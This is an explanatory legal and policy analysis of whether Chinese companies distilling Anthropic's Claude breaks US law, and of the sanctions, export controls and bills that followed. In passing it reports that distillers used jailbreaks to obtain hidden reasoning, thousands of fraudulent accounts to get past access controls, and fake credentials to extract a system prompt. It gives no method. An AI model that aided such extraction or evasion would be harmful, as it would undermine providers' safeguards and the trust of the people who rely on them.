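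Anthropic could easily prove that it had a contract with each customer and that each customer broke it. Customers accept the terms by clicking a button when they sign up, and courts routinely enforce such agreements. Both customers broke the ban on training competing models, and the disguised one also broke other rules, such as the ban on bypassing Anthropic's protective measures.

Harm is harder to prove, because the accused companies may have paid for every answer. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude, for example, would have cost about $390,000 at 2,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens. If a court measured harm by the price of the service, Anthropic could recover at most about that much, even if MiniMax had paid nothing. Anthropic's main complaint is that it loses business to a competitor that used Claude to improve its own model. This loss could be far larger, but Anthropic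 would have to show how much of the improvement came from Claude.

If a company claims that larger loss, the defendant can also argue preemption, which means that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that protect the same rights as copyright. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had scraped its site. The judge accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data, but found that X was using standard terms to claim a copyright owner's control over posts it did not own. Anthropic's position is similar, because its terms give customers whatever rights exist in Claude's answers and then restrict how customers may use those answers.

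Most courts have nevertheless allowed contract claims to proceed, and a claim based on a paid API contract is stronger than one based on a free website's terms. This defense is also less likely to defeat Anthropic's account rules than its ban on training, because the account rules concern conduct rather than copying.

When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping posts, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. In March 2026, a federal judge rejected that argument when deciding which court should hear the case, and sent the suit back to state court. The ruling would help Anthropic if it sued a distiller, who would probably make the same argument.

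The named customer could also challenge the training ban under antitrust law, since Anthropic sells access on the condition that buyers do not use it to compete. In 2024, a court let a similar claim against LinkedIn proceed. The customer would have to show that the condition harmed competition as a whole, which would be difficult while several companies sell comparable models.

A contract binds only the parties to it, and Moonshot may never have accepted Anthropic's terms if it bought access from a reseller or bought logs of other people's conversations. Anthropic could sue the reseller, but to hold Moonshot liable it would probably have to show that the two had worked together. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that a plaintiff must prove who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. Anthropic says it has traced some accounts to particular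 researchers, which would help, but it would have to show a court the evidence it has so far withheld from the public.

Variant calls Anthropic's claims against the Chinese companies "a right without a remedy", because Anthropic could win a judgment but rarely enforce it. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* quotes Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator, making a similar point about conduct outside the United States. This view is right for most of the accused companies but may be too pessimistic for Alibaba, which has shares trading in New York and a cloud business in the United States. Chinese courts have also enforced a few American money judgments since 2017, but they can refuse on public-interest grounds and probably would in a dispute this political.

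Even a clear breach of contract is a private wrong rather than theft, and the usual remedy is compensation. Sokhansanj argues that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a website's terms.

### Copyright

To win a copyright case, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original expression from the work. A distiller copies only the model's answers, and American copyright protects only what humans create. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt alone generally does not make a person the author of the result. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* reports that the office also rejected the argument that Congress should change the law to counter foreign companies that distill American models.

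Even if courts did protect the answers, Anthropic would have trouble claiming ownership, because its terms give any rights in them to the customer. The distiller would therefore own the text that Anthropic accused it of copying.

Variant considers two less direct theories. Anthropic could claim copyright in Claude's weights and argue that Claude's answers are adaptations of them, as a film is an adaptation of a novel. But an automated training process sets the weights, which work more like a machine than a piece of writing. Anthropic could also claim copyright in its selection of training data. The answers do not reveal that selection, though, and much of the data belongs to other people.

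The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, seems to fit the disguised customer better. In 2007, a court found that Ticketmaster would probably win under the act against a company selling bots that got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. But an earlier court had dismissed a claim against a competitor that entered a database with someone else's password, because using a valid password did not break the lock. A false account is closer to the borrowed password. The act also applies only if the lock protects a copyrighted work, so the original difficulty over copyright remains.

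Patents are no more useful, because a distiller does not copy a patented method by reading a model's answers. Sokhansanj notes that the labs have not claimed otherwise.

### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue over the misappropriation of a trade secret. The company must have information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. It must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the defendant must have acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. Reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made, is a proper means.

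Anthropic's trade secrets include Claude's weights, its design and the methods used to train it. A distiller sees only Claude's answers, which Anthropic sells to its customers.

The named customer therefore has a strong defense. It bought a product, studied how it behaved and built a competitor, as companies have always done. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing theory, in which the secret is the model's full set of abilities, learned at a cost of billions of dollars, and distillation takes it. This theory is weak because the student model never receives the teacher's weights. It develops its own weights that produce similar answers, much as a soft-drink company might taste a rival's cola until it can make something similar without taking the recipe.

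The best precedent for Anthropic is *Compulife v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums, and anyone could look up a quote online. A competitor used a bot to collect millions of quotes. The court held that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that collecting more quotes than a person could by hand might be improper.

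A distiller also collects more answers than any ordinary customer would need. But the bot copied a large part of Compulife's existing database. Claude's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, so the distiller is not reassembling a hidden collection. Sokhansanj also thinks the case does not extend to distillation, partly because it involved alleged copying of software code. Variant is somewhat more open to the argument, but says no court has accepted that a model's outputs can stand in for the secrets behind them.

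The disguised customer is in a weaker position because it lied to get access. Misrepresentation is an improper means, so this customer probably cannot claim that it reverse engineered the product lawfully. But if it received the same answers as any paying customer would, Anthropic still has to explain what secret it took, because lying to get something does not make it a secret.

Hidden reasoning is the most promising candidate for a trade secret, because providers withhold it and competitors want it. In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged that Chinese companies had used jailbreaks to obtain reasoning that providers hide. If the agencies can prove this, Sokhansanj's main factual reason for dismissing the trade-secret claim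 no longer holds.

Anthropic would still have a difficult case. The reasoning behind one answer to a school mathematics problem is worth almost nothing, so Anthropic would have to argue that thousands or millions of chains of reasoning together form a secret. A defendant could reply that a provider whose model reveals its reasoning in response to a clever prompt has not protected that reasoning well enough. Some of the disputed text was also never hidden, since Claude was writing new text on request when DeepSeek allegedly had it reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

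Just Security, which favors strong penalties, calls it a "novel question" whether outputs extracted on this scale are trade secrets. The answer matters for sanctions because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act applies only to trade-secret theft.

The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, and uses the same definition of a secret. Ordinary trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison. The defendant must have intended to benefit someone other than the owner and known that the owner would suffer. The Act's other offense, economic espionage, carries up to 15 years. For that, the defendant must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which is an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates.

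The public allegations do not establish that Beijing controlled the six companies. The agencies say only that Beijing was probably aware of what the companies were doing. In July 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and two senators introduced a bill to make such control easier to prove, as the committee announced in *Moolenaar, Cornyn, Cotton Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026). The bill would treat companies based in countries designated as foreign adversaries as instrumentalities of their governments, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft*. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that Beijing controlled Moonshot, for example, but would still have to identify a trade secret that Moonshot took.

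### Hacking and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it an offense to obtain information, secret or not, by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Claude's answers are information and a distiller requests them deliberately, so the dispute would be about authorization.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The court held that he had not violated the law, because he was entitled to see the information and had only misused it. The named customer is in much the same position, because Anthropic gave it access to Claude and it used the answers for a purpose that Anthropic forbids.

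A customer that disguises its identity is at more risk, especially after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. Variant thinks Anthropic would have a solid case against a distiller that kept creating fake accounts after Anthropic clearly revoked its access. Sokhansanj also thinks the CFAA is more promising than trade-secret law. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court affirmed the convictions of people who used other people's credentials on a state website to get protected records.

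The comparison with *Cuomo* is imperfect, because a distiller with a false account often uses credentials that Anthropic issued, although to a fictitious person. A defendant could also argue that Anthropic had banned individual accounts but never told the company behind them to stay out. Anthropic's bans on coordinated networks would be good evidence against that argument, and a letter formally revoking a named company's access would be better evidence.

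A company that sues under the CFAA must also show at least $5,000 in losses. Courts disagree about what counts as a loss. Some accept the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defenses, which in Anthropic's case would surely exceed $5,000. Others look for harm connected with the computer systems, and a distiller that pays for its requests does not damage Anthropic's servers. Prosecutors can bring a basic unauthorized-access charge without proving such a loss.

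Wire fraud is another possibility, although neither Variant nor Sokhansanj discusses it. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant deliberately schemed to obtain money or property through false statements about something important, and used an electronic communication that crossed state or national borders. The disguised customer clearly makes false statements, and they matter because Anthropic would refuse the account if it knew the truth. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can be guilty even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss, so paying full price may not protect the disguised customer.

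The harder question is whether the distiller obtained property. In 2023, the Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli v. United States* that depriving someone of information needed for a business decision does not deprive them of property, so a prosecutor could not simply argue that Anthropic lost the chance to choose its customers. The prosecutor would have to persuade a court that Claude's answers, or the computing time used to produce them, are property. Free credits obtained under false names, or payments with stolen cards, would make the case much simpler.

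A prosecutor could also accuse the named customer of fraud, because it agreed to a ban on training that it intended to break. This seems a stretch, because it could turn many deliberate breaches of a website's terms into serious crimes. The Supreme Court rejected the government's reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren* partly to avoid that sort of result.

Any indictment of people in China would be largely symbolic unless they left the country. In 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial in the United States.

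The claims are weaker still when a company trains on a Chinese model that someone else distilled from Claude. Variant expects American developers to do this with open-weight Chinese models, and says that Thinking Machines has done so for its Inkling model. Such a developer has no contract with Anthropic covering the training and has not accessed its systems. Trade-secret law might still apply, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers someone who uses a secret knowing that another person obtained it improperly. But Anthropic would have to prove that the original distiller took a secret.

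### What the House committee proposed

The House Select Committee on China has called for much tougher treatment. In April 2025, it said DeepSeek had probably used "unlawful" distillation techniques, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. On 16 April 2026, it published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a broader investigation of how China acquires American AI technology.

The 2026 report covers distillation and chip smuggling in a part headed "What China Must Steal". But the committee explains that it uses "steal" in a broad strategic sense. It writes that some of the conduct is plainly unlawful, while some exploits "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". It does not specify which description fits distillation.

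The House Select Committee on China recommends treating "adversarial distillation as industrial espionage". It wants Congress to direct the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats to assess whether systematic distillation by "state-affiliated firms" threatens national security. The bureau would then refer suitable cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

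The committee also wants Congress to make adversarial distillation a category of controlled technology transfer, which would bring it under rules like those for exports. Its proposed definition covers a distiller who does any one of these things:

- gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- breaks terms of service that forbid using a model's outputs to develop a competing system

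The last item would cover the named customer, who lied to no one and probably did not violate the CFAA. A private company could then decide what counts as a controlled transfer by changing its terms of service. Sokhansanj worries about this kind of expansion and thinks the government should pursue false accounts and evasion instead of treating model outputs as property.

In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress that it should create "new statutory tools to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". His proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly make such distillation a crime.

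### The closest court cases

A few American companies have sued one another over information extracted from AI systems. RIIPL, a law and policy institute at Rutgers University, reported on a suit filed on 26 February 2025 in which a company accused a competitor of misappropriating trade secrets and breaching a contract by extracting data from a generative AI. Variant describes another 2025 case, in which the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused Doximity of using fake healthcare-professional credentials to extract OpenEvidence's system prompts, the hidden instructions that guide a model's replies. Sokhansanj mentions a trade-secret suit over jailbreaking that settled before a court considered the merits.

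OpenEvidence alleges conduct much like the disguised customer's. But a system prompt is far easier to call a trade secret than millions of answers produced on request, because it is a fixed text that a company has written and kept hidden. A victory for OpenEvidence would help Anthropic show that using false credentials is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, but it would not settle whether Claude's answers are secret.

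Other AI trade-secret cases are about employees. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's complaint that OpenAI had poached staff to get confidential information, but allowed xAI to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). A month earlier, a jury had convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputing systems. The House committee calls this the first US conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Distillation does not involve access to internal files like those the engineer copied.

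### The American companies' own training data

Many people find it hypocritical of American AI companies to complain about distillation, because they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. According to Just Security, Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" after the company's February report. Beijing has also accused Washington of double standards. Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Accuses China of ‘Industrial-Scale’ Theft of AI Tech* notes that the Trump administration itself has argued that training on copyrighted material should count as fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

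The main American rulings on this question date from 2025, and they reached different conclusions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that training Claude on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning it used the books for a very different purpose. But he did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies, and the company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books, but he warned that such training would be illegal in many other cases. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a third judge rejected fair use for a company that had copied legal summaries to train a competing research tool. Ross appealed, and the appeals court had not ruled as of August 2026, according to Variant.

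These rulings do not make distillation legal. They are about copying works by human authors, but the answers a distiller copies probably have no copyright, so it will rarely need a fair-use defense. Fair use is also no defense to hacking or wire fraud charges, and it does not directly excuse a breach of contract.

They would matter if a court found that Claude's answers had copyright protection. The distiller could then cite *Bartz* and argue that it only learned patterns from the text, as Anthropic did with books. Anthropic could cite *Ross*, because the distiller's model competes directly with Claude, whereas a chatbot does not replace a novel in the same way. This difference matters because courts give a lot of weight to whether a copy takes the original's market. But Anthropic would have to be careful, because authors and publishers, who continue to sue, could quote its arguments back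 to it. In late 2026, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million over its use of the lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*, and two publishers and a group of authors brought three suits against the companies behind Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

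The judge in *Bartz* also considered Anthropic's training separately from how it got the books, and found fault only with how it got them. By that standard, an American company that trained on pirated books and a Chinese company that used false accounts are open to similar criticism.

Just Security replies that the two are not equivalent. The Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and come from a rival state, whose military could benefit. This gives the US government a reason to act whatever the American companies have done, but it does not make those companies' own position more consistent. More practically, the article points out that authors can sue American AI companies in US courts. The authors in *Bartz* obtained $1.5 billion that way, while Anthropic has little prospect of collecting anything comparable from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

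## Which penalties were threatened, and which were imposed?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened twice in two days to use sanctions, which the US government can impose on a foreign company without suing it. On 21 July 2026, he told Fox Business that the administration would examine some of the best-known Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property. He said that if foreign developers were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* covered the interview.

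On 22 July, when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Bessent threatened a second penalty. According to Axios, he wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies carry out covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft".

Bessent did not say where that line is. Its location hardly matters for some penalties, because the government can impose them on any foreign company it considers a threat. Others require the theft of a trade secret, and no court has decided whether a model's answers can qualify as a trade secret.

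As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have imposed any penalty explicitly for distillation. It has taken several measures that affect the accused companies, but it gave other reasons for them.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list and usually refuses the licenses. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote whom to add.

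Of the penalties Bessent could have meant, listing a company has the fewest legal obstacles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the government to list foreign parties it determines to be a threat to national security and foreign policy. The bureau can do this without advance notice or public comment, and it does not have to prove a crime or show that Claude's answers are a trade secret.

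The committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but by June 2026 Commerce had not published the decision, so it had no effect. More than 100 other companies had also been approved for the list but not added, according to the Reuters report in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

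The committee's reasons for approving DeepSeek are not public. A State Department official had said in 2025 that the company supported China's military and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Anthropic did not accuse DeepSeek of distillation until February 2026, so its evidence probably did not influence the decision.

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average. Koren and Spicher (2026) reported in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that it added none from any country between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. They connect the pause to the trade truce that followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025.

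After the same meeting, the US suspended a rule that applied the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50% owned by them. Koren and Spicher say this rule had added controls on an estimated 20,000 companies in China. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, listing Alibaba, for example, would not automatically restrict its subsidiaries.

Commerce added Z.AI, one of the six accused companies, to the Entity List in January 2025, long before Bessent's threat. The company has continued to release strong open-weight models. If the September advisory is right about Z.AI, being on the list for more than a year did not stop it from distilling American models.

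### What a listing would do to Moonshot

If Commerce put Moonshot on the Entity List, the listing would affect the company's access to chips less than one might expect. Exporters already need a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer itself is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

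A listing would extend the license requirement to nearly everything else Moonshot gets from the United States, including ordinary servers, networking equipment, commercial software and technical support. Moonshot could replace much of this with Chinese products, at some cost and delay.

It would be harder to stop Moonshot from using chips in other countries. Kratsios said the company had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had probably trained its models by accessing them in Thailand, according to the German broadcaster DW. If Moonshot was the buyer, the existing rule already required a license. If a Thai company bought the servers and rented them to Moonshot, a listing might not cover the sale, because Moonshot would be neither the buyer nor the recipient.

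A listing would also not clearly forbid Amazon or Google from renting computing power to Moonshot. Commerce has held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The chips stay in the data center, and the customer only sends instructions and receives results. A listing would, however, cover software that Moonshot downloads from these companies.

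The House of Representatives voted on 12 January 2026 to change this. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would let Commerce regulate remote access by foreign users as it regulates shipments. Senators have introduced a version of their own. Even without such a law, many cloud companies would probably refuse a listed customer. Just Security expects a listing to require American cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms to screen their customers much more carefully.

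A listing would not directly prevent distillation either. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so access to it is also sold as a remote service. A listing would give American companies another reason to look for false accounts, but would not make those accounts easier to find.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would also not remove its published models from American computers. The list restricts only what people send to a company, and an American developer who downloads Kimi K3's weights sends Moonshot nothing that needs a license. Anyone who already has the weights could keep running them, and American hosting companies could continue to offer K3 on their own servers.

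Putting Moonshot on the list would probably damage its sales more than it reduced the free use of its models. An American company that sends its unpublished source code to Moonshot's servers, as it might when using Moonshot's own paid API, could be exporting software to a listed company. Many cautious businesses would also stop using K3 in any form. Axios wrote that listing Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", which is closer to the truth for the paid API but too strong for published weights.

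### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions are much harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and forbid Americans to deal with those responsible. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes their names. Americans must then freeze any property in which a named company has an interest, and generally may not pay, supply or buy from the company. The freeze also covers any business in which the named parties together own 50% or more.

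Bessent might not need a new declaration of national emergency. A 2015 executive order, which later presidents amended, authorizes sanctions for malicious cyber activity and covers the large-scale misappropriation of trade secrets for commercial advantage. To use that part of the order, the Treasury would have to treat distillation as misappropriation of trade secrets. The president could avoid the question of whether it qualifies by issuing a new order aimed at distillation.

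Blocking sanctions would end Moonshot's paid business with Americans and most of its payments in dollars. Foreign banks would probably avoid the company too, because they need access to the American financial system. Sanctions on Alibaba would have far wider effects, because its shares trade in New York and many American funds own them.

The effect on open-weight models is uncertain. Just Security says blocking sanctions would reach payments, hosting arrangements and licenses, and would raise "hard questions" for American companies that have built products on Chinese models. A company that built on Moonshot's models may never have paid Moonshot, but it uses the weights under Moonshot's license, so OFAC could argue that it is dealing in Moonshot's property.

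An American user would have at least two replies. IEEPA does not allow the president to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. In 2020, federal judges relied on this exception when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. No court seems to have decided whether model weights are informational materials. They are published files, but a judge might think a program for writing software has little in common with a book.

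The other reply comes from a 2024 case about Tornado Cash, software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. A federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the software that nobody could change or control, because they were not anyone's property. Moonshot likewise can't control the copies of K3 that people have downloaded, but it may still own rights in the model, so the comparison is imperfect.

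The government could reduce the disruption by issuing general licenses, which permit certain dealings with a sanctioned company, or by giving users time to switch to another model. Just Security, which supports sanctions, recommends both.

### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to sanction foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed, or be reasonably likely to contribute, to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

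Once the president finds that a company meets this test, he must choose at least five sanctions from a list of twelve. *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (King & Spalding, 2026) sets out the list, which includes freezing the company's property, putting it on the Entity List and banning Americans from investing in it. Other choices are much milder. The president could deny the company help from the Export-Import Bank, oppose loans to it from international institutions, exclude it from federal contracts, limit its loans from American banks to $10 million and bar its officers from the United States. Those five would satisfy the law but would probably do Moonshot little harm.

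PAIPA lets the president sanction those who took a trade secret, anyone who gave significant support to the theft, and a company's chief executive and board members. If distillation counted as trade-secret theft, the law could apply to resellers that supplied false accounts, and to a company that knowingly trained on the answers the resellers collected.

But PAIPA applies only if there was a trade secret. The president decides this without a trial, so he could act before any court has ruled on distillation. A sanctioned company could then challenge the decision in court. Judges usually defer to the government on what threatens national security, but they would be less likely to defer on what "trade secret" means.

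The first use of PAIPA involved no such doubt. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defense contractor, pleaded guilty to selling eight components of secret hacking tools to a Russian broker. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates under the act. The law firm King & Spalding sees this as a sign that the administration will also sanction intermediaries that resell stolen technology.

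### The model theft bill

Congress has been considering a law specifically on distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) describes the bill as a response to foreign extraction attacks on closed-source American models, so it presumably would not cover distilling an open-weight model such as GPT-oss-20b.

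The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to work out which foreign companies had attacked American models and who had run the networks of fraudulent accounts. Officials would also have to study the methods used, any help from foreign governments and the role of distillation in each company's development. They would report to Congress 30 days later and publish a list of the attackers, then update the report every year for three years.

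The bill could lead to penalties but would not require them. Commerce and the committee responsible for the Entity List would vote on whether to add each attacker and certain companies it majority-owned. The president could also freeze the attackers' property under IEEPA. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped distilling.

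The president can already do most of what the bill provides for. The bill would mainly force the government to investigate and to name the companies it held responsible. It would also define the forbidden conduct, so the government would not have to show that a model's answers are trade secrets. The vote on the Entity List might change little, because the committee reportedly approved adding DeepSeek in 2025 and Commerce then held back the listing. The government would find it harder to withhold the list of responsible companies, which the law would require it to publish.

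The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Some supporters want a narrower bill. In July, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) argued that existing laws were probably inadequate but that the bill needed changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Just Security suggested in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

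Another bill would take a defensive approach by having NIST, the government's standards agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### The order against DeepSeek

The first measure against an accused company after Bessent's threat was an order for federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the order on 20 October 2026 but dated it 24 July, two days after Bessent's post on X. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives a detailed account.

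Despite the timing, the order was probably not a response to the dispute over Kimi K3. DHS issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, after a council of federal agencies reviewed DeepSeek and recommended action. The act gives a company 30 days to object to such a recommendation, so the process must have begun before Moonshot released K3.

DHS's stated reasons concern security, not how DeepSeek trained its models. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad powers to access private companies' systems. DHS warned that DeepSeek's apps collect personal information and that officials' prompts could give China useful intelligence. It also cited research that found serious vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.

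The order requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. This goes further than the concern about Chinese servers would justify, because an agency can run published weights on its own computers without sending its data to China. DHS also gave a reason that would apply in that case, which is that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses.

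DeepSeek probably lost little business. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State had already restricted the use of DeepSeek. The new order does not apply to private companies or individuals, and agencies can ask for exceptions within 60 days. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order.

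### The sanctions over Linwei Ding

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used PAIPA to sanction five Chinese entities for the theft of American AI secrets. The sanctions concern Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of taking the company's confidential AI files. They are not the sanctions Bessent had threatened, and none of the five entities is among the six companies accused of distillation.

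Ding had founded one of the five sanctioned firms, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and claimed it could reproduce Google's infrastructure. Another, the startup program MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The other three have links to MiraclePlus, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

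According to the notices reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Update, Part 1* (2026), the government froze the MiraclePlus funds' property, banned American investment in them, limited their loans from American banks, and barred them from both banking and foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction. The State Department had chosen the same five penalties for the Russian broker's companies in February. It did not use the Entity List in either case.

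In both cases, an American court had already convicted the person who took the secrets. PAIPA does not require a conviction, but a conviction makes sanctions much easier to defend. The government has no comparable verdict against a distiller.

Ding's case also shows how hard it can be to prove that a theft served the Chinese state. After the verdict, the judge threw out the charges of economic espionage, and Ding received a one-year prison sentence. Prosecutors have appealed the decision to drop those charges. The trade-secret convictions were enough under PAIPA, which does not require the thief to have worked for a foreign government.

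### Computing power abroad

A Commerce rule on advanced chips in overseas data centers took effect on 19 November 2026 and is likely to hurt the accused companies more than any other measure. It addresses Chinese companies renting chips that someone else owns, which a listing of Moonshot might not cover.

Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers data centers anywhere in the world, and it also applies when the owner of existing chips starts renting them to such companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

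The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so about 760 of them reach the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same score. That is about 2.7 times the threshold, so the rule would cover even a training run of that modest size if it took place abroad. The rule adds linked data centers together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

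Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Commerce also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations. The Thailand requirement could affect Moonshot if Kratsios was right that the company used chips there.

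The rule could delay Moonshot and Z.AI by as much as The Business Times reported, but that depends on how many licenses Commerce grants and how well it can tell who is using a foreign data center.

The official reason for the rule is that Chinese companies could use remote computing to get around existing chip restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does not mention distillation, but it does say, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Bessent's department therefore helped write a restriction that could seriously harm the companies he had threatened. He may have had distillation in mind, but the rule would also make sense simply as a way to enforce the chip restrictions.

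The rule is badly targeted as a penalty for distillation. It applies to Chinese companies that nobody has accused of distilling American models, and it would still apply to Moonshot if it stopped distilling. If the government wants to change how these companies behave, it needs a penalty that depends on what they do.

### A listing for an Alibaba subsidiary

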